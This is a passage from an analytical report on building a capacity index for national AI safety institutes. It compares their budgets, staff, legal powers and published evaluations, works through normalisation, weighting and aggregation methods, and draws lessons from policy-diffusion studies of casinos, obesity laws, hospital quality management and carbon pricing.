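On these five reports, the simple count with shared credit is 2.5 for the United States and 2 for Japan. The graded totals are 1.875 and 1, so Japan falls from 80% of the American figure to 53%. The whole difference comes from one grading question, because both Japanese reports relied on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University.

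The Japanese institute's grade of 0.50 does not reflect the best part of its work, which was investigating a low score. An institute that published the score without investigating it could have received the same grade. In the first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute examined the logs and found that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After staff changed three settings in the software that passes information to the model, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, putting GLM-5.3 ahead.

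A fifth question could be whether the institute reported a check on its own set-up. The American reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 would pass, because CAISI first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out configuration errors. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists quality assurance among the points on which members of the international network agree, along with methods clear enough for others to replicate the results.

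The network has not settled what institutes should disclose, which complicates the grade's third question. In its essay, Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive details, such as data on chemical and biological weapons. A report on those subjects should get credit on the third question if it explains what it withholds and why. Otherwise the grade would favour institutes that test models' mathematical ability over those that test whether models can help with weapons.

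"Before release" needs a definition too. Customers could use Kimi K3 from 16 July, but Moonshot AI did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July, four days after the joint report. A company cannot take back published weights, so a report that appears between the two dates can still be useful to governments. The table uses the date of first public availability because it is easier to establish, but a careful coder would record both. This question also favours institutes with good access to American developers, whatever the quality of their tests.

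### Output as part of the score or as a check on it

The capacity score could reasonably include published evaluations, since an institute could have plenty of money and staff without testing anything. Reports are also available where other figures are missing. Japan has no confirmed budget, for example, but its October reports show that it can run a demanding test, notice a false result and correct it. Other governments can also see reports, but not rented servers or unfilled posts.

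One objection to counting published evaluations is that an index that adds budget, staff and reports partly counts the same thing three times, since a budget pays for staff and staff write reports. Publication also depends on secrecy, on developers and on an institute's choice of work, none of which is capacity. A published index would also give institutes a reason to split their reports to raise their count.

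The British and American totals are a good test of the two views. Each institute has 6.5 reports after credit for joint reports is shared. But the British institute has over 100 technical staff, and the only estimate for the American one, from 2024, is about a dozen. On those figures, the American institute produced roughly eight times as many reports per person. It may be unusually productive, or the staff estimate may be out of date. The count also leaves out most of what the British institute publishes, including its software and its research on controlling AI agents. Printing staff and reports side by side would lead a coder to investigate this discrepancy, which an index that averaged them would obscure.

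Published evaluations are therefore more useful as a check, at least while so few institutes have a complete count. A large budget with no reports after two years would be a reason to find out whether the work is secret or has not begun. Reports from an institute with no known budget would show that its missing figures are not zeros. Published evaluations could also settle some of the doubtful cases in a binary count, since one original test of a named model is enough to show that a body tests advanced AI. The lack of a published test is much weaker evidence that a body does no testing, because institutes do not publish all their work.

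## Turning the measures into one score

A capacity score has to combine pounds, people and legal steps, which have no common unit. Whoever compiles it must choose a scale and a weight for each measure, and a formula to combine them. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A composite indicator merges several measures into one number, and the handbook treats building one as closer to a craft than to applying settled scientific rules.

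### Inputs for four institutes

Four institutes have enough figures for a worked example.

| Institute | Annual budget | Staff | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $80.5m | 100 | 0 |
| United States | $10m | 12 | 0 |
| European Union | Missing | 50 | 4 |
| Japan | Missing | 23 | 0 |

Nearly every entry involves an assumption:

- The British budget is the £60 million plan at about $1.34 to the pound, without the £120 million pledge. "Over 100" technical staff becomes exactly 100.
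- The American budget is the ceiling for 2026, and the staff figure is an estimate from 2024.
- The European staff figure is a 2024 forecast for the AI Office's safety unit, because most of the office does other work.
- The Japanese staff figure is second-hand and undated, and may include people who are not technical.

The main calculation leaves out computing power because no institute has published a usable number for it. It also leaves out published evaluations because nobody has counted the AI Office's.

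### Putting money and people on one scale

The most common method of normalisation is min-max, which gives the lowest institute 0 and the highest 1:

x = (X − Xmin) / (Xmax − Xmin)

Japan scores (23 − 12) / (100 − 12) = 0.125 on staff, and the AI Office scores 0.43. The American centre scores 0, although it employs about a dozen people, because the formula gives 0 to the lowest value in the group. Replacing the minimum in the formula with zero solves this. Each score is then a share of the highest figure, so the American centre gets 0.12, Japan 0.23 and the AI Office 0.50.

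A logarithmic scale narrows the gaps. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an index of pluralism in AI, uses this formula for counts:

x = min[1, ln(1 + X) / ln(1 + Xref)]

There, Xref is the 95th percentile, which stops one extreme case from setting the scale. With only four institutes, Xref has to be the highest value instead. The American centre then scores 0.56 on staff, Japan 0.69 and the AI Office 0.85.

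With a logarithm, doubling a small team adds about as much to the score as doubling a large one. That is plausible if the first few engineers make the difference between running tests and running none. The OECD describes a United Nations index of technology that used logarithms for telephones and electricity because they matter most in the early stages of development. But a logarithmic scale is a poor way to measure how much testing an institute can do in a year, since a hundred people can do far more than twelve.

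The formula's score for a budget also depends on the unit. The American centre scores 0.54 if budgets are in millions of dollars and 0.89 if they are in single dollars, because adding 1 makes almost no difference to a large number and the logarithms of two large numbers are close together. Budgets have no obvious unit, unlike counts of people or reports. Min-max scores avoid this problem because they are the same in any unit.

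### Whether money can make up for missing staff

Suppose an institute has scores x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Three common aggregation rules are

Arithmetic mean: A = Σₖ wₖ · xₖ

Geometric mean: G = Πₖ xₖ^wₖ

Minimum: M = minₖ xₖ

The arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum differ in how far a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another. A hypothetical institute that scores 0.9 on budget and 0.1 on staff gets 0.5 under the arithmetic mean, 0.3 under the geometric mean and 0.1 under the minimum. An institute that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5 under all three.

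The arithmetic mean lets money replace staff at a fixed rate. On the share-of-leader scale with equal weights, one staff member adds as much to the score as $805,000, because each is 1/100 of the leader's total. Doubling the weight on budget relative to staff would lower the equivalent of one staff member to about $400,000. A compiler who considers these rates absurd should change the weights or the rule for combining the measures.

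With the geometric mean, the rate at which one measure can make up for the other depends on the institute's starting scores. For the institute that scores 0.9 on budget and 0.1 on staff, a small gain in staff raises the combined score nine times as much as an equal gain in budget. With the minimum, a higher budget can't make up for low staffing, so extra money adds nothing to the score until the institute has hired more people.

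The United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 to make it harder for a country to offset poor health or schooling with high income. A similar argument applies to an institute's budget and staff, because money can pay for contractors and cloud computing, but the institute still needs people who can design a test and notice when it has gone wrong.

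Legal powers are harder to include because a geometric mean is zero if any of its components is zero. The British, American and Japanese institutes, which score zero on legal powers, would therefore have no capacity, despite their published tests. The *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which ranks 135 countries and territories, has the same problem. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, tested a geometric mean by adding 50 to each score on a 100-point scale and subtracting 50 from the result. This avoids the zeros, but the choice of 50 is arbitrary and can determine who ranks first.

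An arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, because a large budget can make up for having no right to see a model. Neither rule describes how powers and resources work together, since an institute with a right of access but no staff could not use that right. This is another reason to keep the legal step separate.

### Filling in two missing budgets

A compiler can avoid guessing a missing value by calculating the score twice, with the missing measure at 0 and then at 1:

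A_low = Σ wₖ · xₖ over the known measures

A_high = A_low + Σ wₖ over the missing measures

With equal weights on budget and staff, the AI Office scores between 0.25 and 0.75 and Japan's institute between 0.12 and 0.62. The upper limits assume that neither has a larger budget than Britain's institute. These ranges overlap too much to rank the two.

Other evidence can narrow these ranges. Most institutes had about $10 million a year in 2024, according to CSIS. If Japan's budget is between half and twice that, it is $5 million to $20 million a year. The AI Office's €46.5 million of start-up money is about $53.5 million at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. Its annual budget would be the full $53.5 million if it spent the money in one year, or $10.7 million if it spread the money over five. With these budgets, the AI Office scores between 0.32 and 0.58 and Japan between 0.15 and 0.24, so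 their ranges no longer overlap.

The alternative is to estimate a single value. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this when rating AI governance in 40 countries. The index shares several authors with the *Global Index for AI Safety*. When a figure is missing, it multiplies the country's previous year's figure by the indicator's average growth across all countries. If there is no earlier figure, it uses the country's score on the rest of the indicator. If the whole indicator is missing, it uses the country's score on the wider group that contains the indicator.

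Neither step works well for institutes. The British plan falls by 9% after its first year, while the American request would raise the centre's base by 145%. The average of the two is 68% growth, which describes neither institute and would be a poor assumption for a third.

Estimating a missing budget from the staff score gives the AI Office a budget score of 0.50, or about $40 million, and Japan 0.23, or about $18.5 million. This adds no information, because it counts staff twice, and it hides the fact that the budget is missing. The estimates are still somewhat reasonable, since the British and American budgets both come to roughly $0.8 million per staff member. Using the average of the staff and powers scores would be worse. It would give the AI Office a budget of about $60 million, largely because the law lets it test models and fine companies.

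Leaving the gap blank can give the same score as filling it from staff. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) drops a missing item and rescales the remaining weights, so the AI Office would score 0.50, its staff score. Adeleke and colleagues make the same point about indices in general and prefer to estimate missing values from similar countries. When they replaced their estimates with zeros, most countries hardly moved in the ranking, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda shifted by at least ten places.

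All these estimates are less reliable if a figure's size affects whether it is missing. The OECD gives the example of rich households, which are less likely to report their income. Governments may likewise be slower to publish small budgets than large ones, in which case estimates based on published budgets would be too high. No statistical test can confirm this pattern from the incomplete data.

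Ranges are therefore the better way to judge ranks. Where the calculations below need a single figure, they assume $10 million for Japan and $17.8 million for the AI Office, with its start-up money spread over three years.

### Four ways to choose weights

Equal weights are the usual default. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* uses them because they stop an evaluator from adjusting the weights after seeing which country benefits. It allows other weights only if the evaluator declares them before scoring and justifies them by the research question. The OECD, however, notes that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence about what matters.

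The effect of equal weights also depends on how the compiler groups the measures. If budget, staff and powers each get a third of the weight, resources get two-thirds in total. If the compiler first averages budget and staff into a resources score, then averages that with powers, resources and powers each get half. Both methods could accurately be called "equal weights", but Britain leads the AI Office by 0.67 to 0.57 under the first and trails it by 0.50 to 0.68 under the second.

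Experts can set the weights instead. For the first edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, members of its core team each divided 100 points among the parts of the index, considering relevance and data quality. Government frameworks and actions received 80% of the weight. The 2026 edition gives government policy 60%, enabling conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and civil society 10%, partly because the data on civil society are less comparable. Dividing points this way makes the judgements visible, and the OECD considers it workable for up to 10 or 12 measures. For AI safety institutes, a panel would be hard to find, since many of the people who know what testing requires work for the institutes being scored.

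Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal components analysis finds the combination of measures that captures the most variation between cases, so it gives more weight to measures that rise and fall together. In the worked example, budget and staff have a correlation of 0.95, while powers are almost uncorrelated with staff and slightly negatively correlated with budget. The first component would therefore give powers a small negative weight, and an institute would lose points for gaining the right to test a model. The weights reflect how the measures vary across the four cases, which does not show what an institute needs. The OECD also warns against such methods when the sample is small compared with the number of measures.

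A latent-variable model treats capacity as something unseen that each measure reflects with some error:

xᵢₖ = θᵢ + εᵢₖ

Here θᵢ is the true capacity of institute i, xᵢₖ is its standardised score on measure k, and εᵢₖ is the error, with variance σₖ². If θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across institutes, and the errors are normal and independent, the best estimate is

θ̂ᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢₖ / σₖ²) / (1 + Σₖ 1/σₖ²)

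so a more precise measure gets more weight. The variance of the remaining uncertainty is 1 / (1 + Σₖ 1/σₖ²). In a hypothetical case with error variances of 0.25 and 1, the first measure has four times the weight of the second, and the standard error is 0.41. If the first measure is missing, the model relies on the second and the standard error rises to 0.71. That is an attractive way to handle gaps, because an institute with fewer figures gets a wider range instead of a falsely exact score.

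A latent-variable model has three problems here. Its errors are unlikely to be independent, because a government that overstates an institute's budget will probably overstate its hiring too. Staff and legal powers also don't reflect the same hidden quality, since a parliament can grant powers to an institute that has nobody to use them. Finally, there is too little data. Even this simple version needs an error variance for each measure, and the example has only twelve cells, two of which are guesses. The model could become useful once about twenty institutes each publish several comparable figures.

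### A stated weight and its real influence

A measure with a weight of one-third can determine much more or less than a third of the result. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total and teaching for 11%. Teaching has less influence because staff differ less in their teaching scores.

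Giving the three measures equal variance does not fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each has almost three times the influence of publications, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other and the total counts both.

Paruolo and colleagues measure influence by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one measure could be held fixed:

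Sₖ = Var[E(y | xₖ)] / Var(y)

Here y is the index and E(y | xₖ) is its expected value for a given score on measure k. When the relationship is a straight line, Sₖ is the squared correlation between the measure and the index. The Sₖ values can add up to more than 1 when measures are correlated.

They applied this to six published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income 33%, yet fixing enrolment would have cut the variance by 81% and fixing income by 84%. In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of measures had equal weights, but fixing one would have cut the variance by 64% and fixing the other by only 6%. For most of the indices, no set of positive weights could have produced the influence the compilers had declared.

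The same calculation for the four institutes, using squared correlations and a third of the weight on each measure, gives these results:

| Measure | Stated weight | Influence on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 33% | 83% |
| Budget | 33% | 56% |
| Legal powers | 33% | 22% |

The figures are only illustrative because they cover just four cases. In them, staff have nearly four times the influence of powers even though the weights are equal, because staff and budget overlap and powers separate only one institute from the rest. A compiler who wanted powers to matter as much as staff would need to state that aim and check the result.

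In an arithmetic mean, the weights set rates of exchange between the measures, like the $805,000 per person above. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that compilers stop presenting weights as the importance of each measure, and publish each measure's actual measured influence on the score alongside them.

### Which ranks survive

The scores below use equal weights. "Share of leader" divides each figure by the highest one. The legal step is divided by 4, which assumes the steps are equally far apart. The shifted geometric mean adds 0.5 to each score and subtracts it at the end.

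| Calculation | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget and staff** | | | | |
| Share of leader, arithmetic mean | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Share of leader, geometric mean | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Share of leader, minimum | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic scale, arithmetic mean | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| **Budget, staff and powers** | | | | |
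| Share of leader, arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Share of leader, geometric mean | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of leader, shifted geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Share of leader, minimum | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic scale for budget and staff, arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Britain ranks first on resources under any choice of positive weights or increasing scale, because it has the largest budget and the most staff even when both missing budgets are set to the top of their ranges. Adeleke and colleagues call this absolute dominance and consider it the best protection a rank can have.

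Once the score includes powers, which institute ranks first depends on how the measures are combined. With an arithmetic mean of the central figures, the AI Office overtakes Britain when powers have more than 39% of the weight and budget and staff share the rest equally. Because the AI Office's budget is uncertain, that threshold could be anywhere from 29% to 41%. A logarithmic scale also puts the AI Office first. So does a geometric mean, unless the compiler adds 0.5 to every score, though adding 0.1 instead keeps the AI Office first.

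The AI Office ranks above Japan in every row. This order is fairly robust, but it could reverse under the minimum if the AI Office's budget were near the bottom of its range and Japan's were near the top.

Japan's lead over the American centre is the least secure. Under the geometric mean, a Japanese budget of $5 million would reverse it. Under an arithmetic mean, the lead would also reverse if Congress granted the $27 million that NIST has requested for the centre and budget had more than 34% of the weight. A careful index would rank the two institutes equally.

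Adding a measure can change the scores more than changing the formula. If published evaluations are added to budget and staff, with shared credit for joint tests, the American centre's score rises from 0.12 to 0.41, passing Japan's 0.22. Nobody has counted the AI Office's reports, so its score could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.57, which could put it above or below the American centre.

Larger indices have similar weaknesses. Adeleke and colleagues compared 47 versions of their ranking, changing the scales, weights and formulas, and found that geometric means altered the ranks most. Even among the linear versions, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. They calculated their published ranges from 15 linear versions with arithmetic means, after removing each country's highest and lowest rank. They argue that these versions match the design of their index. But the selection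 excludes the formulas that changed the ranking most, so the published ranges understate how much the choice of formula matters. For the institutes, publishing every version is safer and takes only nine rows.

### Absolute capacity and national size

An institute with a hundred staff is a larger effort for a small country than for a large one. The OECD advises scaling measures by population, income or a similar quantity to compare small and large countries fairly.

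Dividing by population changes the order, moving Japan above the EU's AI Office. With round population figures, Britain has about 14.5 institute staff per ten million people, Japan 1.9, the European Union 1.1 and the United States 0.4. Singapore is not in the worked example, but its reported S$10 million a year is about US$1.28 per resident, assuming a Singapore dollar is worth US$0.77. That is slightly more than Britain's US$1.17, though the money may come from the earlier set-up grant.

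Scaling by population makes sense for measuring a government's commitment, but less sense for measuring what an institute can do. A Singaporean team would need as many engineers and chips as a British one to run the same test, even though Singapore has fewer people.

Zeng and colleagues' AGILE Index averages total and per-person scores where appropriate, so a country that scores 5 on the total and 3 per person gets 4. For institutes, that average would describe neither commitment nor capacity. An index should print both scores and let users choose the one that fits their question. The effective number below uses absolute figures because it measures how capacity is distributed among institutes.

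### The effective number of institutes

A total of capacity does not show whether one institute has most of it. The effective number of institutes does. Let each institute's share of the total be

pᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

and add up the squares of the shares. If n institutes are equally strong, each share is 1/n and the sum is n · (1/n)² = 1/n. Turning the sum upside down gives back n. The general formula is therefore

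N_eff = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

Squaring gives large shares more influence, so the effective number falls towards 1 as one institute comes to dominate. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. The introduction to adoption curves describes ten hypothetical institutes, two with a score of 1 and eight with a score of 0.05. Their effective number is 2.9.

The four institutes have 54%, 27%, 12% and 6% of their combined staff. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.385, so the effective number is 1 / 0.385 = 2.6.

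| Basis | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Binary count | 25% | 4.0 |
| Staff | 54% | 2.6 |
| Budget | 68% | 2.0 (range 1.7 to 2.7) |
| Budget and staff, share of leader | 60% | 2.3 |
| Budget and staff, logarithmic scale | 34% | 3.8 |

The budget result is a range because of the two missing figures. Logarithms compress the differences between institutes, so shares calculated from them make capacity look almost evenly spread, as the last row shows. Ordinary min-max scores are also unsuitable because they give the weakest institute a zero, which removes it from the calculation and lowers the effective number of institutes, measured by staff, from 2.6 to 2.0. Raw staff or budget figures are the best basis for shares, which need a scale on which zero means none and double means twice as much.

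The effective number can fall while capacity grows, so it should always appear beside the total budget. If Britain spent its whole £120 million pledge in one year on top of the existing plan, the four institutes' combined budget would be far larger, but the effective number would drop from 2.0 to 1.3. Including the other institutes in the field would raise the effective number, though not by much if their budgets are small.

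### Publishing the measures without a total

Some compilers prefer not to combine measures. The OECD describes a long dispute between people who think a summary number captures something real and attracts attention, and people who think the work should stop once a good set of indicators exists. The second group's main objection is that the weights are arbitrary.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for the risks of advanced AI. Each country gets one of five grades on each indicator, and the writing group does not combine the grades into an overall score or ranking. The group includes the AGILE Index's first two authors, Zeng Yi and Lu Enmeng, although that index does have overall scores and rankings.

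The worked example strongly supports this approach. Britain is well ahead on both budget and staff, while the AI Office alone has the top score for powers. The three columns make this clear at once. Totals of 0.67 and 0.57 hide it and make the two look similar, although they have almost opposite strengths. A total also gives governments a reason to raise whichever measure is easiest to improve.

One reply is that leaving out the total does not remove the judgements. The World Internet Conference still uses rules to aggregate the answers to 130 yes-or-no questions into its 22 grades. On the indicator for coordination and regulation, a national AI safety institute can lift a country from the lowest grade to the next, and is required for the top grade, but makes no difference for the two grades in between. The assessment also has the usual weakness of a binary count, because it records only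 whether an institute exists and whether there is public funding for AI governance.

Another reply is that a weighted adoption curve or a spatial lag needs one number for each institute. Readers who see only separate columns may also combine them in their heads, with weights that nobody can inspect, whereas a published formula is open to criticism. But a researcher can use one measure at a time, running the analysis once with staff and again with budget to see whether the conclusion holds, without deciding how much budget should count the same as one staff member.

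Combining the measures into one score also does little to make the data easier to read here. Merging 22 indicators for 24 countries spares readers a table of 528 cells, but three measures for ten institutes fit on half a page. A study should therefore mainly report the separate measures, with ranges for missing values and the legal step in its own column. If it must have a single number, staff in full-time equivalents is the best candidate once institutes report it consistently. It has a true zero, needs no exchange rate and is the only resource measure for which all four institutes in the example have at least an estimate.

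## What studies of other innovations found when they measured extent as well as adoption

Governments and organisations often adopt something for different reasons than they later do more of it. Researchers have measured extent as well as adoption for casinos, obesity laws, hospital management, carbon prices and major technologies. The two measures led to much the same conclusion about diffusion only for obesity laws.

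As early as 1976, Downs and Mohr found that most studies of innovation neglected extent and recorded only the date of first adoption or whether adoption had happened.

Replacing that record with a weighted total can create a different problem, because the total mixes two outcomes. If a is 1 for governments with an institute and c is the institute's capacity, the average capacity across all governments is

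E(a · c) = P(a = 1) · E(c | a = 1)

Suppose a scandal raises the chance that a government creates an institute from 20% to 40%, but the hurried new institutes have an average budget of $5 million instead of $10 million. The average across all governments is $2 million either way, so a weighted total would show neither change. Researchers need to analyse the two outcomes separately before they combine them.

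### Casino compacts in American states

An American Indian nation that wants to open a casino on its land must first reach an agreement, called a compact, with the state. Some states sign only one compact, while others sign more with other nations. Boehmke and Witmer (2004), in *Disentangling Diffusion*, used the number of compacts to measure the extent of each state's adoption. They call the first compact "innovation" and later growth in the number "expansion".

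As predicted, the study found that learning from other states affected whether a state signed its first compact, but not how many more it signed. Economic competition between states affected both. A plausible reason is that a state with a casino can learn from its own experience and needs its neighbours' less, while each new casino across the border can still take away customers.

The usual method in this field, event history analysis, could not have tested the prediction about expansion. It follows each state until it adopts a policy and then drops it from the data. Boehmke and Witmer instead used an event count model, which keeps the state in the data and explains how many compacts it signs each year. A simple model of this kind is

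log λᵢ(t) = α + β · Lᵢ(t) + δ · Lᵢ(t) · aᵢ(t − 1)

Here λ is the expected number of new compacts, L measures what other states have done, and a is 1 if the state already has a compact. The influence of other states is β before the first compact and β + δ afterwards. If learning matters only for the first compact, β is positive and β + δ is close to zero.

Measuring extent therefore changed the conclusion. A study of first compacts alone would have found that states learned from one another, and readers might have assumed that learning also explained the later growth of Indian gaming.

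The design supports this reading reasonably well, since Boehmke and Witmer derived different predictions for the two mechanisms and tested both on the same policy. But the number of compacts depends both on a state's willingness to sign them and on how many Indian nations have land in the state and want a casino, so a state may stop at two because nobody has asked for a third.

Compacts also differ in the types and scale of gambling they allow the nation to offer, and some require payments to the state. Conner, Franklin and Martinez, in *Gambling on Decentralization*, examined compacts and amendments from 1990 to 2010 and found that revenue-sharing terms and market restrictions had different effects. A count of compacts measures extent better than a yes-or-no variable does, but it would still add 1 for either one of the largest casinos in the world or a small card room.

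### Obesity laws and what each model counts

Many policies have several parts, and a government can adopt any number of them. Boehmke (2008), in *Approaches to Modeling the Adoption and Diffusion of Policies with Multiple Components*, gives the example of pain management, for which an expert group recommends eight measures. A researcher using a yes-or-no variable has to decide whether a state needs one, four or all eight measures to count as having a pain-management policy.

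Boehmke compared the available models using obesity laws that American states passed between 1998 and 2005. He sorted the laws into eleven components, including school nutrition, physical education and nutrition labels in restaurants. The states adopted components 405 times. Only 215 of these adoptions were a state's first law on that component, so a record of first adoptions would leave out 47% of them.

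Let Yᵢₖ(t) be 1 if state i adopts component k in year t, and 0 otherwise. The models differ in how they use these values.

- *Separate models* explain Yᵢₖ(t) with a different equation for each component. They allow every component to have its own causes, but rare components provide little data.
- *A pooled model* explains the same Yᵢₖ(t) with one equation for all the components. This turned 384 state-years into 4,224 observations.
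- *A combined model* explains whether a state adopts anything at all in a given year, or maxₖ Yᵢₖ(t). It can stop at the state's first law or continue afterwards.
- *A count model* explains how many components a state adopts in a year, or Σₖ Yᵢₖ(t). It can also adjust for the number of components left to adopt, since a state that already has nine of the eleven can add only two more.

Boehmke used each model to test whether a state was more likely to act if its neighbours had. The table gives the estimated effect with its standard error in brackets. The signs and levels of certainty are directly comparable between types of model, but the sizes of the effects are not.

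| Model | Outcome | Effect of neighbours' adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Adoption of one particular component | Only one of ten effects significant, and it is negative |
| Pooled | First adoption of each component | 0.217 (0.036) |
| Pooled, with a separate baseline for each component | First adoption of each component | 0.036 (0.045) |
| Combined | First adoption of any component | −0.074 (0.111) |
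| Combined, continuing after the first law | Any adoption in the year | −0.049 (0.070) |
| Count (negative binomial) | Number of components adopted in the year | 0.033 (0.059) |
| Count (linear) | Number of components adopted in the year | 0.017 (0.121) |

The combined model of first adoption, which is the closest to a binary count of institutes, shows no clear influence from neighbours. The two count models don't either, so measuring how much each state did changed little about the findings on diffusion.

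The count models changed a conclusion about domestic politics. States in which different parties shared control of the government adopted fewer components, and this effect was significant at the 10% level in both count models but in neither of the combined ones. The combined models leave out how many components were included, although about two-thirds of the state-years with any activity included more than one.

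The data are too imprecise to rule out diffusion. In the negative binomial model, an effect of 0.033 means that one more unit of activity by neighbours is associated with about 3% more adoptions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8% fewer to 16% more. Neither measure detected an influence, but this is weaker evidence than if both had shown that there was none.

The pooled results show a risk in combining measures of an institute's capacity. Neighbours appear to have a strong influence when the components don't have separate baseline rates of adoption, but the estimate falls by 83% and is no longer significant when they do. This is probably because some components were much more widely adopted than others. School nutrition laws passed in 32 states and restaurant labelling laws in only three, so a state and its neighbours would often both have the first and lack the second even if they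 had ignored one another.

The count is also a weak measure of extent because its components do not all have the same aim. Twenty-two states passed laws that protect food companies from lawsuits over weight gain, and each of these laws counts as much as a ban on sugary drinks in schools. So do gestures like "Walking Wednesday", which encourages parents to walk to school with their children. The causes of adoption also differ between types of law. States with more overweight residents were more likely to pass laws to raise awareness of obesity but less likely to protect food companies, and a single pooled effect would average these opposite relationships.

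*Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, a review of the field by Matthews and Boehmke (2026), describes two ways Shipan and Volden modelled three parts of anti-smoking policy. In 2006 they treated the parts as repeated instances of one process, and in 2008 they treated them as distinct events in a pooled model. Researchers have since pooled more than a hundred policies at a time, and one database covers over 700. Matthews and Boehmke caution that the simplest pooled models assume every policy spreads in the same way, which becomes less believable as the policies become more varied. They describe multilevel models as a remedy, since these let an effect differ from policy to policy around a shared average.

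### Quality management in American hospitals

Extent can also mean how closely an adopter follows a standard version. Total quality management, a set of practices for reducing errors and improving an organisation's performance, spread widely among American hospitals. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) combined surveys and archival records to study how more than 2,700 hospitals implemented it.

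Hospitals that adopted the practices early tailored them to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took on the standard form and gained legitimacy, meaning that others regarded them as proper, well-run hospitals. A yes-or-no record of adoption would not have shown this difference.

Westphal and colleagues also expected a hospital's connections to have opposite effects on early and late adopters. Early adopters with many partners that had introduced quality management would depart further from the standard form, perhaps because they could learn from their partners' experience what suited them, while late adopters with many such partners would follow it more closely. The results supported this.

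A simple equation shows why a study that ignored timing could miss both effects:

conformity = α + (β + γ · t) · partners

Here t is the year of adoption and "partners" is the number of partners that have adopted. Suppose β is −3 and γ is 1. An extra partner that has adopted then lowers conformity by 2 points for a hospital that adopts in year 1 and raises it by 2 points for one that adopts in year 5. If the sample has equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, so partners appear not to matter.

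The large sample makes it unlikely that the pattern arose by chance, but its cause remains uncertain because nobody assigned hospitals to adopt early or late. Hospitals with skilled managers may have adopted sooner and also adapted the practices better, which would explain both their timing and their efficiency. The measure itself could also produce part of the pattern, since the first hospitals to adopt had no established standard to follow.

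Studies of motives offer some support. *The Sequence of Isomorphism* compares surveys on quality management in universities and the health sector, and argues that organisations' reasons for adopting new management tools change during a wave of reform. Asking managers about motives is more direct than inferring them from the form an organisation chose, but managers may give the reasons that sound best.

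The hospital study measures how closely each hospital conformed to the standard form, which budgets and headcounts can't measure. A small hospital could copy the form in every detail, and a large one could spend heavily on its own version. Capacity and conformity are therefore separate kinds of extent, and neither can be inferred from a high score on the other.

### Carbon prices weighted by emissions

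Carbon pricing is the closest parallel to a capacity-weighted index of institutes, because governments can adopt it in name while charging very little or exempting most polluters. Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery (2020), in *The political economy of carbon pricing*, built a measure that accounts for both. It averages the price over all of a jurisdiction's emissions, including those that no tax or trading scheme covers:

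P = Σⱼ sⱼ · pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the price under scheme j and sⱼ is the share of emissions it covers. Suppose one country charges $100 a tonne on 10% of its emissions and another charges $20 on 60%. A binary count gives each country a 1, and the first country's headline price is five times the second's. Weighted by coverage, the prices are $10 and $12, so the second country is slightly ahead.

Dolphin and colleagues used the measure to study countries, American states and Canadian provinces. They found that the average carbon price remained low in nearly all the places that had one. Political and economic conditions mainly affected whether a government introduced carbon pricing at all. The price level depended heavily on its previous level.

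A study of adoption alone would have correctly identified the political obstacles to a carbon price, but it could not have shown that overcoming them usually led to a low price, or that the same conditions were much less useful for explaining how high the price was.

The evidence that politics matters less for the price level is not as strong as it looks, because persistence can hide a slow influence. Consider a model in which this year's price depends on last year's and on a political condition x:

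P(t) = ρ · P(t − 1) + β · x

If x rises by one unit and stays there, the price rises by β in the first year and eventually by β / (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and β = $0.50, the first-year effect is 50 cents and the final effect is $5. A short series could easily fail to show an effect that builds up this slowly. Politics may also have determined the starting price, which then stayed much the same.

The measure has an advantage rare in policy research, because its weights reflect how much of the problem a policy reaches and no panel of experts has to judge how important coverage is relative to price. Emissions have a natural unit, the tonne, and researchers can calculate the share a scheme covers from its legal scope and emissions data.

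### When technologies arrive and how much people use them

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 technologies across countries over the last two centuries. They separated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from how intensively people there eventually used it.

Newer technologies reached poor countries with a shorter lag behind rich countries than older ones had, but the gap in intensity of use grew. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in arrival dates account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity account for the divergence during the twentieth.

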